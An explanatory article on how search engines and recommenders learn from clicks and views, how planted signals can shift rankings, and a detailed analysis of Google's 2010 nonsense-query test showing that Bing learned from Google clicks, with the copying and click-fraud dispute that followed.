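# Manipulating search and recommendation rankings with planted clicks, queries and views

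## How clicks, queries and views become rankings

Search engines, online shops, video sites and social platforms decide what to show people partly based on what earlier visitors did. A search engine counts clicks on its results, a video site logs which clips people watch in one sitting, and a music service adds up plays. A behaviour signal is a record of a user's action that a ranking system takes as input. Anyone who can produce these signals can try to push a page, product, video or song up or down a list, and people have done so since at least the mid-1990s, using software, hired workers and organised volunteers. A planted signal is a behaviour signal that someone produces to change a ranking, and the target item is the item whose position they want to change.

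Link spam, fake reviews and click fraud are related to planted clicks but work differently. Link spammers build web pages that link to the target, which fakes endorsement by publishers rather than interest from visitors. Fake reviews work mainly by persuading readers, though a fake star rating is also a planted signal wherever the service sorts by ratings. Click fraud, in the strict sense, means clicking a paid advertisement without any interest in it. The advertiser pays for the click, so the fraud succeeds even if no ranking changes. People also use the term loosely for any fake click.

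### Why services learn from behaviour

The main alternative to recording users is paying judges to grade how well each page answers each query, following written guidelines. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, describe such judgments as "slow and expensive to collect". They compared the judgments with interleaving experiments, in which a search engine mixes two rankings into one list and credits whichever ranking supplied the results that people click. Detecting a very small difference in quality took about 5,000 judged queries or about 50,000 user searches, which a big search engine can collect from ordinary use.

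Judges also have to guess what the searcher meant. In a 2013 post on the blog of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, Craswell and Radlinski gave the example of "florida songs", which could mean songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. Trained experts have trouble telling which, and only the person who typed the query knows. (They still wanted the experts, who are better at spotting a page stuffed with advertisements or an abandoned health blog.)

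Outside web search, it is often infeasible to have experts grade results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, give company intranets and personal document collections as examples, where clicks are the only plentiful evidence. For online shops, *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018), a study of eBay's search logs, calls click data "essentially free and abundant".

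Clicks also reflect changes in what people are searching for. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), deciding on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google, cited an example from a Google document in which people searching for "us open" want golf in June and tennis in September. A grade given to a result in June would therefore be wrong by autumn.

Regulators now treat these records as essential to rival search engines. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with competing search engines. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) page lists uses for the data that include ranking, spelling suggestions and deciding which sites to index.

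### From a click to a changed ranking

*Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) gives an unusually complete account of how clicks become rankings. All three researchers worked at Microsoft Research and used data from a major search engine.

The service first logs the query, the results it displayed and what the person did next. In its earlier ruling on Google's liability, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) said that click data includes which results a user clicks, whether and how quickly the user comes back to the results page, how long the cursor hovers and how the user scrolls. A browser or toolbar can also log the whole clickstream, which is the sequence of pages a person visits and links they click. Agichtein and colleagues had eight weeks of logs from people who had agreed to the recording,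 with over 12 million interactions on 1.2 million different queries.

Google then filters invalid traffic, which the Commission's decision, as reported in PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals* (2026), defines as queries, impressions (displays of a result) and clicks that do not come from real people or from genuine interest. Google blocks some queries before it produces a results page, and its click-spam systems flag suspicious clicks afterwards. The definition covers both programs and people hired to click on pages they don't care about, but the hired people are presumably harder to detect because only their motive is fake.

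Next, the service aggregates the remaining data. Agichtein and colleagues regarded any single user as unreliable, so they averaged behaviour over all sessions for each pair of query and web address. The averages covered how often people clicked, how long they stayed on the page, and how far both figures departed from normal. A shop or video site may aggregate by item or by pair of items. When one user views two items in the same session, which is called co-visitation, the site counts this as evidence that the items are related.

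An engine can use the aggregated numbers as features, meaning inputs to a ranking model alongside hundreds of others such as matching words and incoming links. Agichtein and colleagues trained a model of this sort on grades from human judges, so those grades determined how much weight clicks got. An engine can also use clicks as training labels, the answers that a model learns to predict. A planted click then has a wider effect, because it changes how the model scores items in general, possibly including queries and items that the manipulator never touched. Changing what a model learns by inserting data into its training set is called data poisoning.

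The simplest use is to re-rank a finished list. Agichtein and colleagues tested this formula:

score = w / (I + 1) + 1 / (O + 1)

Here O is the page's original rank, I is its rank judged by user behaviour alone, and w is the weight given to behaviour. A page with no logged behaviour gets only the second term. Suppose w is 1 and planted clicks have moved the page in fifth place to first on behaviour for its query. Its score is 1/2 + 1/6, or 0.67. If nobody has ever clicked the original top result, it scores 1/2, and the fifth page moves above it. If the original top result ranks second on behaviour, it scores 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83, and stays above the fifth page.

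In one study, adding user behaviour improved the accuracy of a ranking algorithm by as much as 31%. The researchers wrote that real feedback can be "noisy (or adversarial)", but their logs came from consenting volunteers, so the gain is little evidence of how well the methods work when somebody is trying to fool them.

### Search results, recommendations and popularity lists

A search engine scores items against a query, so planted clicks for one query mostly affect that query's results, unless the engine also trains a model on the clicks.

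A recommender has no query to work from. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design as a function that estimates how likely a given user is to engage with a given item in a given context. The system scores many candidates and displays those with the highest scores. Matrix factorisation is a classic method whose basic idea survives in current systems. It gives each user and each item a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers. The score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. With only two numbers per list, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) get a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The system works out these numbers from all users' past behaviour. If many fake users watch both an obscure film and a famous one, the two films' numbers become more similar,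 and the obscure film starts to score well with real fans of the famous one.

Popularity lists (most downloaded, most played, trending) are the simplest of these systems. In the basic version, the service counts an action, sorts items by the count and shows everyone the same list. A manipulator can move an item up the list by inflating its count, without knowing anything about users' tastes.

### Position bias and the feedback loop

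Position bias is people's tendency to click results that are already near the top, partly because they never look further down. Joachims and colleagues model the chance of a click as the product of two probabilities: the chance that a user examines a result, which depends on its rank, and the chance that the user clicks it after examining it, which depends on its relevance.

The table uses invented numbers to show the consequences. In this example, 80% of searchers look at the first result and 40% look at the second. Page A appeals to 30% of the people who look at it, and page B to 20%. The engine starts with A on top, and each row covers 100 genuine searches. The corrected score is the number of clicks divided by the share of people who look at that position.

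| Situation | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Corrected score, A | Corrected score, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first, B second | 24 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Same order, plus 20 planted clicks on B | 24 | 28 | 30 | 70 |
| B first, A second, planting over | 12 | 16 | 30 | 20 |

An engine that sorts by raw clicks ranks B first after the second row. In the third row the planted clicks have stopped, but B still wins by 16 clicks to 12, although fewer people like it, because ranking first brings it more clicks. An attacker only has to start this loop, since genuine users will then keep it going.

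Dividing clicks by the examination rate, which is essentially the correction Joachims and colleagues propose, breaks the loop. In the third row, A's corrected score is again the higher one, and A returns to the top. But while the planting lasts, the correction helps the manipulator. A click in second place counts twice as much as a click in first place because the examination rate there is half as high. B needs 17 planted clicks to pass A when the engine sorts by raw clicks, but only 5 when it sorts by corrected scores. Joachims and colleagues found their method robust to noise, which affects all pages, but a manipulator's clicks all go to one page.

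Researchers are still working on ways to correct for position bias. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) tests a new method on billions of query-item pairs from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

The same loop is more severe in recommenders, because users cannot click an item that the system never shows them. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. They say the system is more likely to promote creators whose work attracts engagement early, and that this is why click farms (businesses that sell fake engagement) and bots exist.

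Experiments with real people confirm that popularity can reinforce itself, within limits. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an online music market with 48 songs that all began at zero downloads. In one version, they listed the songs by current popularity. According to *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016), popularity reinforced itself for all but the very best and worst songs. In a 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the true popularity order for 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. *Culling the Herd* interprets that experiment more modestly, saying that songs tended to drift back to their true rank.

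The effect also appears on working websites. Tucker and Zhang found in *Long Tail or Steep Tail?* that the most popular vendors on a wedding site gained further when visitors could easily see what earlier visitors had clicked. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Muchnik and others of a social news site, where a single early positive vote on a comment raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32%, and ratings were on average 25% higher after five months. An early negative vote had no significant effect, apparently because other users corrected it.

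### Why thin data is easy to move

Planted clicks have more effect when there are fewer genuine clicks to outweigh them. If the results for a popular query collect 10,000 clicks a week, 300 of them on the target page, twenty planted clicks raise the page's share from 3% to about 3.2%, a change too small to notice. If the results for another query have had only six clicks in a year, all on other pages, the same twenty clicks give the target page 77% of the total. The same applies to a new video with a dozen views or a chart that opened this morning.

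Searches that very few people make are called tail queries. They account for most distinct queries, and each leaves very little data behind, even at Google. Agichtein and colleagues reported that more than 50% of queries were unique, with no earlier feedback to draw on. Two decades later, Google's first scheme for sharing data in Europe left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in identical words over 13 months. It also withheld click figures for results that fewer than five signed-in users had viewed. PPC Land reports that these two rules together removed 90 to 100% of distinct queries but only 30 to 40% of search volume.

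Smaller search engines have even less data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited a comparison of 3.7 million distinct query phrases on Google and Bing, in which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. That gap made Bing a natural place for Google's 2010 test with planted clicks.

Ignoring user behaviour until there is plenty of it would hurt a service most on rare queries. In testimony that the court cited in 2025, a witness said that the rarer and more specific a query is, the more likely it is to benefit from more data. An extra genuine click is therefore most useful on the same queries where a planted click does the most damage. Newer language models ease the problem because they can generalise from queries with data to queries without, and the court described Google's as designed to "fill holes" in click data. But it also found in 2024 that generative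 AI had not materially reduced the need for user data, and Google's older click-based signals remained in use beside the new models.

### Three levels of success

People who say that planted signals "worked" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about particular cases comes from confusing them. The first is that the service accepted the signal, meaning it logged the click or view, did not filter it out, and added it to its counts. The second is that the target item moved in the ranking. The third is that, as a result, real users clicked, bought, watched or believed something they otherwise would not have.

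Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The twenty clicks on the popular query may well pass every filter without changing the ranking. A page can also reach first place for a query and get no visitors from it because nobody types that query.

In *Hits and misses*, Hanson and Putler (1996) report an early experiment on real users of a large commercial online service. They repeatedly downloaded one program from each matched pair, which raised the download count that indicated its popularity. Subscribers then downloaded the inflated programs substantially more, so the false count attracted users as a high rank does elsewhere.

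Godinho de Matos and colleagues measured the effect of rank itself on sales in an experiment with a telecommunications company. For 24 weeks from July 2012, the company randomly changed the order of films, and their displayed numbers of likes, in a "most popular" menu from which 22,043 customers rented at $1.30 to $5.20 a film. Moving up one place raised a film's weekly sales by 4% on average. But an artificially promoted film sold 15.9% less than a film that had earned the same place, collected 33.1% fewer likes, and slid back down fairly quickly. Each place a film was artificially moved had an 84% smaller effect for the best-known quarter of films than for the rest, probably because customers already had opinions about those films.

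## Google's planted clicks on Bing, 2010 to 2011

In December 2010, Google planted clicks to find out whether Bing was learning from what people did on Google. About 20 engineers searched Google for nonsense words and clicked on results that had nothing to do with them. Within two weeks, Bing was showing some of those pages for the same words. The case is unusually clear because Google controlled the planted searches and clicks and described how it produced them, and Microsoft confirmed the general mechanism.

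### Misspellings and a rise in overlap

Google first became suspicious of Bing over a misspelling of tarsorrhaphy, a rare eyelid operation. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, which broke the story on 1 February 2011, reported that a Google search for "torsoraphy" returned results for the correct spelling, with Wikipedia's article on the operation at the top. Bing did not correct the spelling and found only four pages, yet it also put the Wikipedia article first. Google (2011) added in a blog post the same day that Bing had originally found nothing for the misspelling and had begun to show the article later in the summer of 2010. If Bing had worked out the right spelling, it could have returned several other relevant pages.

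In October 2010, Google noticed a marked rise, across a wide range of searches, in how many top ten results it shared with Bing and how often both engines put the same page first. Google did not give numbers for either in its post.

The rise in October could have had an innocent cause. Search Engine Land's follow-up article, *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*, reports Microsoft's explanation that Bing had introduced a new ranking algorithm that month, along with a system for testing changes to it. Two engines that are both getting better at finding the right page will return the same results more often. Google could not say why the rise came in October if Bing had been using its users' clicks since at least May.

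### The test

Google made up about 100 queries that it expected nobody to type, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, most of these queries returned nothing on Google or Bing, and a few returned a handful of poor matches. For each query, Google chose an unrelated real web page. The query did not appear on the page or in any link to the page.

Google then wrote code that put the chosen page at the top of its own results for that query. Search Engine Land reported that the company had never before been able to place a page by hand and planned to remove the code afterwards. As a precaution, the page would disappear from Google's results if the query became even mildly popular.

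The engineers received laptops with a fresh copy of Windows, Internet Explorer 8 and the Bing Toolbar, a Microsoft add-on for the browser. Google accepted the toolbar's default settings and switched on Suggested Sites, a browser feature that recommends pages related to the one on screen. The engineers typed the queries into Google from home and clicked the planted results. They started on 17 December, and by 31 December some of the pages were appearing on Bing.

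Between seven and nine of the roughly 100 queries now led Bing to return the page Google had planted, depending on when Google checked. Bing returned a credit union's page for "delhipublicschool40 chdjob" and a page selling hip-hop jewellery for "juegosdeben1ogrande".

### How "hiybbprqag" reached Bing

For the query "hiybbprqag", Google planted a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre, which *Did Bing get busted copying Google?* identifies as the Wiltern. When an engineer typed the query into Google, the browser loaded a results page whose web address contained the word. The engineer clicked the top result, and the browser loaded the seating chart.

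Microsoft could see both steps. *Internet Explorer 8's Suggested Sites and Privacy* explains that the feature bases its suggestions on a collection of the sites users visit. Its privacy policy, quoted by Search Engine Land, said the browser sent the addresses of those sites to Microsoft, and that an address might include search terms. The toolbar's installation page told users that it collected "the searches you do, websites you visit". Google never established whether Suggested Sites or the toolbar had sent the clicks to Microsoft. Its post, as quoted in The Noisy Channel's *Google vs Bing* (2011), said they were sent through "some combination" of the two, or possibly by some other route.

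Microsoft has not published the code that handled the data, but its executives described the next stage to Search Engine Land. Bing looked through the clickstream for addresses that showed someone had run a search. It extracted the query and treated the next page the person opened as a possible answer. It then combined these query-page pairs across users and sites and added the result to its other ranking signals.

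The combined record for "hiybbprqag" would have contained a small group of people who all went to the same seating chart. Edmond Lau, a former Google search engineer quoted in Credit Writedowns' *What's really happening with Bing 'Cheating' and Copying Google Search Results*, thought it would be "stupid" not to show the page if 20 users agreed on it and there was no other evidence.

The last step was to connect the page with the word in Bing's index, the stored record an engine searches to find pages for a query. In Microsoft's *Setting the record straight*, senior vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that Bing used clickstream data to help decide whether a site belonged in the index. Bing may well have found the seating chart already, but it had no data linking the chart to "hiybbprqag" until the clicks arrived. After that, few if any other pages competed with the chart for that query.

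### What the test proved

Google compared its planted results to marked banknotes. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the matches, because Bing would have had to pick the same irrelevant page as Google, out of the whole web, for each of at least seven queries. The information must have come from Google's results pages.

Two explanations are still possible. Bing might have learned from the engineers' clicks, or Microsoft's software might have read the list of results on their screens. Google could have tested which was right by planting some pages that nobody clicked. One commenter proposed this comparison in *Bing search results showing up in Google* (2011), a discussion that the user ZeroMinx started on the forum Hacker News. Another recalled hearing Matt Cutts, the head of Google's web spam team, say that the engineers had sometimes clicked and sometimes not, but this account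 is second-hand and doesn't include any results.

Microsoft's own account suggests that Bing used the clicks. "We're not copying but watching users," Harry Shum, the vice president in charge of Bing's development, told Search Engine Land. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts wrote that the experiment had proved that Bing's rankings incorporated clicks on Google. The companies then argued about whether Microsoft had cheated or Google had committed click fraud, but they largely agreed on the mechanism. Bing may have kept using the clicks after the dispute, since Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2012) quotes Cutts as saying that it still seemed to be doing so when last checked.

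For the queries that worked, Google achieved two of the three levels of success. Bing accepted the planted signals, and the target pages entered its results. Real searchers were unaffected because none of them were typing those words.

### How much the clicks mattered for ordinary searches

Google chose nonsense queries because they were the easiest to test. Cutts wrote that the company believed Bing was using the clicks for "lots and lots" of queries, including common ones. The experiment cannot show whether that was true, because nonsense queries lack the other ranking signals that would normally compete with clicks.

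Google's test showed that Bing gave some weight to user behaviour, but it could not show how much. The re-ranking formula that Agichtein and colleagues tested at Microsoft illustrates why, although Bing's real system was certainly more complicated. Suppose w, the weight that the formula gives to behaviour, is only 0.01. For a nonsense query, the planted page scores 0.01/2, or 0.005, and comes first because no other page scores anything. It would also come first if w were 1. For an ordinary query, suppose that planted clicks make the fifth result rank first on behaviour. Its score rises from 0.167 to 0.172, which is still below the 0.2 that the fourth result gets from its original rank alone.

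In Microsoft's *Thoughts on search quality*, Shum described the clickstream as a small part of an algorithm with over 1,000 signals and features, and dismissed Google's results as "extreme outliers in tail query ranking". The number of signals doesn't show how much each one affects rankings. Cutts quoted the statistician Nate Silver's reply that one input could matter as much as the other 999 combined.

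Search Engine Land's article giving Bing's side of the story also compared the engines on two real but rare queries. For "pontneddfechan", a village in South Wales, four of Bing's top ten results matched Google's, and only the Wikipedia article was in the same position. For "bombilete", a misspelling of the rare word "bombilate", Bing's top result was a definition of the correct word, although Google neither corrected the spelling nor returned that page. Bing could evidently handle some misspellings without help from Google. But two hand-picked queries can't establish how much Google clicks affected Bing's rankings overall, and neither can "torsoraphy", the only real misspelling that Google had made public. Microsoft could have measured the effect by removing Google clicks from its data and comparing the rankings, but the dispute produced no such comparison.

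### The missing control

The engineers clicked only on Google's results, so the test also could not show whether Bing treated Google differently from other sites. Microsoft said Bing did not, and that Google's searches were only one part of a general "search signal" that also covered searches on Amazon, eBay, Yahoo and other sites.

To check this, Google would have had to repeat the experiment on another site with a search box, with engineers typing a made-up word there, clicking through to an unrelated page, and waiting to see whether Bing connected the two. A reader commenting on Cutts's post similarly suggested putting a made-up word on a page at an obscure address, adding a link to an unrelated site, and clicking the link. That version is flawed because Bing's indexing software could visit the page and find the word beside the link without seeing any clicks. A sound control, like Google's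 test, would use a made-up word and a target page with no connection that Bing could find by reading the web. The commenter on Hacker News who wanted unclicked results also suggested planting pages on a different search engine.

The table sets out what each comparison could have shown.

| Condition | If the page appears on Bing | If it never appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted on Google and clicked (the test Google reported) | Activity on Google reaches Bing's results | No sign that it does |
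| Planted on Google, not clicked | Bing is reading Google's results, not only clicks | Clicks are probably necessary |
| Planted on another site and clicked | Bing learns from searches on other sites too | Bing may be treating Google differently |

The control would not have needed many queries. If Bing treated all sites alike and each nonsense query had an independent 8% chance of working, the chance of 36 queries on another site all failing would be 0.92 to the power of 36, or about 5%. If all 36 had failed, that would have been reasonable evidence of special treatment. A few successes would have supported Microsoft, although Bing could still have been giving extra weight to clicks from Google.

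Without the control, people had to rely on Microsoft's word and on guesses about how its engineers would behave. Lau thought Bing's code might have ignored the source of a click at first, but expected that its engineers had at least considered whether a result came from Google. Even a system that ignored the source would have learned a great deal from Google, because Google had 70% of the search market, according to Credit Writedowns.

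### What Microsoft's spelling paper did

Cutts had one piece of evidence that Microsoft had singled out Google's pages. *Learning Phrase-Based Spelling Error Models from Clickthrough Data* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2010) used records of Google searches to improve spelling correction. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work while visiting its research laboratory.

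They needed many misspelled queries paired with the right spellings. They first searched a year of search engine logs for people who typed a query, clicked nothing, then typed a similar query within three minutes and clicked a result. The resulting query pairs contained too many errors to be useful.

The researchers then used three months of logs from a web browser, which Cutts assumed was Internet Explorer. When a user clicks a search engine's "did you mean" suggestion, the address of the next page contains the new query and shows that it came from a spelling suggestion. Sun and colleagues worked out how Google, Yahoo and Bing each marked these clicks in the address, and collected about 3 million pairs of original and corrected queries. In their example, a user searches for "harrypotter sheme park" and then clicks on "harry potter theme park".

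The pairs feed into a standard method of correcting spelling. For a typed query Q, the system looks for the correction C that gives the highest value of

P(Q | C) × P(C)

P(C) is the probability that someone wants to search for C, and P(Q | C) is the probability that a person who means C will type Q. The 3 million pairs help estimate P(Q | C). The researchers counted how often people typed a given phrase in place of the correct one, then divided by the number of times the correct phrase appeared in the data. As a hypothetical example, if 40 out of 1,000 attempts at "theme park" were typed as "theme part", the probability would be 0.04. Because the system works with phrases, it can correct "part" after "theme" even though "part" is a correctly spelled word.

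Sun and colleagues added the new estimates to an existing spelling corrector and tested the result on 15,657 queries that people had checked by hand. Accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4%. The share of misspelled queries corrected properly rose from 49.6% to 57.3%, or about 230 more queries. The results were still improving as the researchers added data, so a longer log would probably have helped.

Cutts called this a concrete example of Microsoft mining data "deliberately and specifically from Google". The researchers did write rules for Google's addresses, but also for those of Yahoo and Microsoft's own engine. The experiment used stored queries, and the paper does not say whether Bing adopted the method. It was also about how to spell a query, while Google was testing which page Bing would show for one.

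The method also doesn't account for "torsoraphy". Sun and colleagues left out cases where a search engine applied a correction automatically, because the user had no chance to accept or reject it, and Google seems to have corrected "torsoraphy" automatically. The general search signal is a better explanation. If some people typed the misspelling into Google and then opened the Wikipedia article, Bing could have linked the misspelling to the article without correcting the spelling.

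The paper shows that by July 2010, when it was published, Microsoft's researchers had browser records of Google searches and knew how to read them. It is therefore technically plausible that Bing's rankings treated Google specially, but the paper is not evidence that Bing's ranking team had chosen to do this.

### Why more than 90 queries failed

Google told Search Engine Land that it did not know why most of the queries had failed. Microsoft said that even when clicks on Google were the only signal available, the Bing algorithm's confidence in those clicks might be too low to use them. That is plausible, but it does not explain why a few of the queries succeeded, and any more specific explanation is conjecture.

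Some queries may have received more clicks than others. Each planted page got about 20 clicks if all 20 engineers ran all 100 queries, but perhaps only one if they divided the list between them. Google's published account does not include whether they divided the list or whether everyone finished it over the Christmas holidays. A rule requiring clicks from, say, 15 different users could have let through only the queries that most of the engineers ran.

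A spam filter may also have removed some of the clicks, since twenty newly installed computers with no browsing history, all searching for gibberish and clicking the top result, would resemble a click farm. Microsoft might also have processed only a sample of its logs, or used data from the toolbar but not from Suggested Sites.

The form of a query does not seem to have determined whether it succeeded. The successful queries included random letters, such as "mbzrxpgjys", and strings containing recognisable words, such as "indoswiftjobinproduction".

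Some pages may just have needed more than two weeks to appear. That soon became hard to check, because publicity led people to write about "hiybbprqag" and the word then had genuine search results.

The Search Engine Land follow-up took the success rate of about 9% as proof that the signal was weak, but whether it was depends on why the other attempts failed. If Bing required agreement among many users, clicks on Google would seldom have affected real users' rare queries either, because few people make each one. But if a spam filter threw out most of the engineers' clicks, it would have let ordinary people's clicks through, and the 9% would understate how much Bing was learning from Google.

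## The dispute over Google's test: copying, evidence or click fraud

On 28 January 2011, Google showed the results of its test to Danny Sullivan, a journalist at Search Engine Land. Google wanted the story published before 1 February, when Cutts and Shum were due to appear together at a Microsoft-sponsored conference on the future of search. The two men argued about the test on stage, and their companies continued the dispute in blog posts for the rest of the week.

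The dispute mixed up three questions: whether Bing was copying Google, whether Google had attacked Bing by planting the clicks, and whether the people who installed Microsoft's software had agreed to let Bing learn from their searches. Daniel Tunkelang, who wrote about the dispute on The Noisy Channel, thought the two companies disagreed about right and wrong but hardly about the facts.

### Was Bing copying?

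Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithm, called Bing's conduct "plain and simple cheating" in an interview with Search Engine Land. He compared Google to a marathon runner carrying a rival who jumps off just before the finish line. In a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *Google on Bing Stealing Search Results*, he wrote that even results Google considered mistakes had started to appear on Bing.

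The misspelling "torsoraphy" best supports Singhal's side, because Google corrected it and Bing apparently just benefited from the clicks. Google minded this most on rare queries, because it put particular effort into them and thought its handling of them set it apart from other search engines.

Mehdi replied on Microsoft's blog, "We do not copy results from any of our competitors." Shum argued that Bing learned from its customers, who had chosen to share their browsing. In his own post for Microsoft, he described the history of the web as one of "collective intelligence", in which companies learn from people's links and clicks. Mintz (2011) reports in *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results* that Shum asked Cutts on stage whether Google owned the data because people had used its search engine.

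Some outsiders agreed with Microsoft. Techdirt, in *Google's Childish Response To Microsoft Using Google To Increase Bing Relevance* (2011), pointed out that Google also ranks pages by watching what people do online, and saw no difference in principle between the two companies' methods. The writer James Gleick, in *Did Bing get busted copying Google?*, thought Microsoft was watching internet users more than it was watching Google.

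Who is right depends partly on how much a click reflects the user's own choice and how much it reflects Google's ranking. Because of position bias, the page that Google ranks first gets more clicks than an equally appealing page below it. Softpedia's *Google Doesn't Use Bing Data from Its Toolbar* similarly says that users will usually select Google's top result. Data on Google clicks therefore largely reflects Google's rankings.

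But when many people skip Google's first result and open the third, they are correcting its ranking, and Bing can also learn something from their clicks that the ranking did not contain. Google's test removed the users' contribution because the engineers clicked on whatever Google had planted.

For at least seven of the test queries, Bing showed a page because Google had chosen it for that query, and it very probably did the same for "torsoraphy". The test did not show Bing taking Google's list of results and republishing it, and Mehdi's flat denial is defensible only if that is what copying means. Weitz, the director of Bing, was more careful. He told Search Engine Land that the word "copy" had "a very specific connotation", and that Bing would see the clickstream and might or might not use it.

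### One signal among a thousand

Microsoft's other defence was that the clickstream was only one of more than 1,000 signals. Nate Silver objected that one signal could outweigh all the others. He also argued that Google's results were more like a finished product than an ordinary signal, because Google had already combined hundreds of signals to produce them, in response to the same queries that Bing was trying to answer. In the longer version of his argument, reprinted in The Lowdown Blog's *Serendipity or Plagiarism* (2011), Silver compared Bing to a restaurant that orders carbonara from a better one across the street, reheats it and perhaps adds some peas.

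The comparison exaggerates how much Bing took, because Microsoft described collecting only the pages that users opened, not the whole list. But Bing learned from the clicks which page answered the query, which is difficult to work out, whereas any search engine can link to a public web page.

Silver's own work shows that using someone else's finished product can be sensible. His forecasts of elections to the US House of Representatives gave about 20% weight to race ratings published by other forecasters. The combination did slightly better than either the ratings or his statistics alone. He declined to judge whether Bing's behaviour was ethical, but he was concerned that nobody outside Microsoft could tell how much of Bing's quality came from its own engineers and how much from Google's data.

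Cutts challenged Microsoft to stop using clicks on Google, and so end the bad publicity, if they really accounted for a thousandth of Bing's relevance. A refusal, he argued, would presumably mean the clicks mattered much more than that. Until Microsoft stopped, he wrote, Bing's results would be open to doubt on every query where they beat Google's, which was unfair to Bing's engineers.

Weitz refused. He told Search Engine Land that Bing would keep the signal unless it harmed relevance, and that it made no sense to exclude such a large amount of traffic. This suggests the clicks were worth something to Bing, but Cutts left out the possibility that a signal can be nearly useless for most searches and still decide the results of a few. If clicks on Google changed the top result for one search in 200, they would barely affect Bing's average quality but could supply many of its good answers to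 rare queries. Shum could then be right that the signal was small, even if Singhal was also right that Bing was benefiting from Google's hardest work.

Weitz and Mehdi also accused Google of copying Bing's design. Weitz asked why work on a user interface deserved less protection than work on a spelling algorithm. That is a fair question about Google's consistency, but it has no bearing on what Bing did. Search Engine Land reported that the search engine Ask.com had used one of the disputed features, a three-column results page, before either company did.

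Sullivan's opinion shifted during the week. He first wrote that Bing should develop its own distinctive results, or "search voice", without using Google's as a reference. After interviewing Shum and Weitz, he was reassured that Bing had no signal made up only of Google searches, but he was still uneasy about cases in which users were in effect reporting back to Bing on what Google was doing. His later view seems about right, although the claim about Bing's signals rests on Microsoft's word.

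### Was planting the clicks an attack?

Mehdi called the test a "honeypot" attack that used "click fraud", and said spammers used the same technique to trick consumers and produce bogus search results. Boulton (2011), in *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*, reports that Shum had made the comparison on stage the day before.

The charge of click fraud is wrong in the strict sense of the term, which covers only clicks on paid advertisements. Google's engineers clicked on ordinary search results that Google had inserted itself. No advertiser paid for the clicks, and the owners of the planted pages, such as the theatre seating chart, had nothing to do with the test.

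Mehdi was using "click fraud" loosely, for any fake clicks that distort search results. Google's test fits that description, since its planted signals changed Bing's rankings. But unlike spammers, who want visitors and so choose queries that people type, Google chose queries that it expected nobody to type. It also made sure that a planted page would vanish from Google's results if the query became even mildly popular. And while spammers hide their work, Google published its method and several of its queries about a month after the first planted pages appeared on Bing.

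The safeguard covered only Google's own results, because Google could not remove a page from Bing. Google therefore exposed another company's users to a risk, though a tiny one. If "hiybbprqag" had become the name of a band in January, Bing's users could have kept seeing the seating chart until Microsoft's own system corrected it.

Mehdi's accusation also weakened Microsoft's position somewhat, because fake clicks on Google can only trick Bing if Bing counts clicks on Google. He accepted this, and wrote that the test had proved nothing the industry didn't already know. But if spammers could use the same method, Bing had a weakness that Microsoft needed to fix, whatever Google's motives were. One reader of Cutts's post concluded that website owners could raise their sites' rankings on Bing by searching on Google in Internet Explorer and clicking on their own sites.

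Even if the test is not called click fraud, critics can still object that Google deliberately fed false data into a rival's live system without asking. Edelman (2011), in *In Accusing Microsoft, Google Doth Protest Too Much*, stressed that the engineers had used computers on which they had specifically authorised Microsoft to examine their browsing to improve Bing. Edelman meant this as a criticism of Google, but it also makes the test look less like an attack, because Google sent its clicks through a channel that Microsoft had opened to the public and did not break into anything. But when Microsoft invited people to share their browsing, it presumably expected them to browse for their own reasons.

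Google had a good reason not to ask Microsoft first, because Microsoft could then have changed how Bing treated the clicks, and the result would have meant little. That reason no longer applied after 31 December, when the first false results appeared on Bing. Google could then have taken its evidence to Microsoft privately. Boulton reports that Shum wished Google had raised its concerns with the Bing team before going to the press. Shum also offered to compare signals and algorithms. The secrecy of the test is easier to defend than Google's conduct over the next month, when it left the false results on Bing and prepared to announce them just before Microsoft's conference.

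### The mapmaker's invented street

According to Mintz, Cutts instead compared Google's test to an invented street that a mapmaker adds to catch copycats, or to a made-up entry in the Yellow Pages. If the street appears on a competitor's map, the competitor cannot have found it by surveying the town.

The comparison with a mapmaker's fake street describes the evidence well. Nothing else on the web connected the planted pages with the nonsense queries, just as the street exists only on the map. Google's trap was also less harmful in one respect, because its fake results were almost impossible to find by accident, whereas a fake street can mislead the mapmaker's own customers.

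Google did more than a mapmaker who draws a fake street and waits for somebody to copy it. It also had its engineers search for the invented words and click on the results, using computers that sent data on this activity to Microsoft. It is as if a rival mapmaker had asked drivers to share their routes, and twenty of the first mapmaker's employees had signed up and reported driving down the fake street. If the street then appeared on the rival's map, that would prove that the rival relied on drivers' reports, but not that anyone there had looked at the first company's map.

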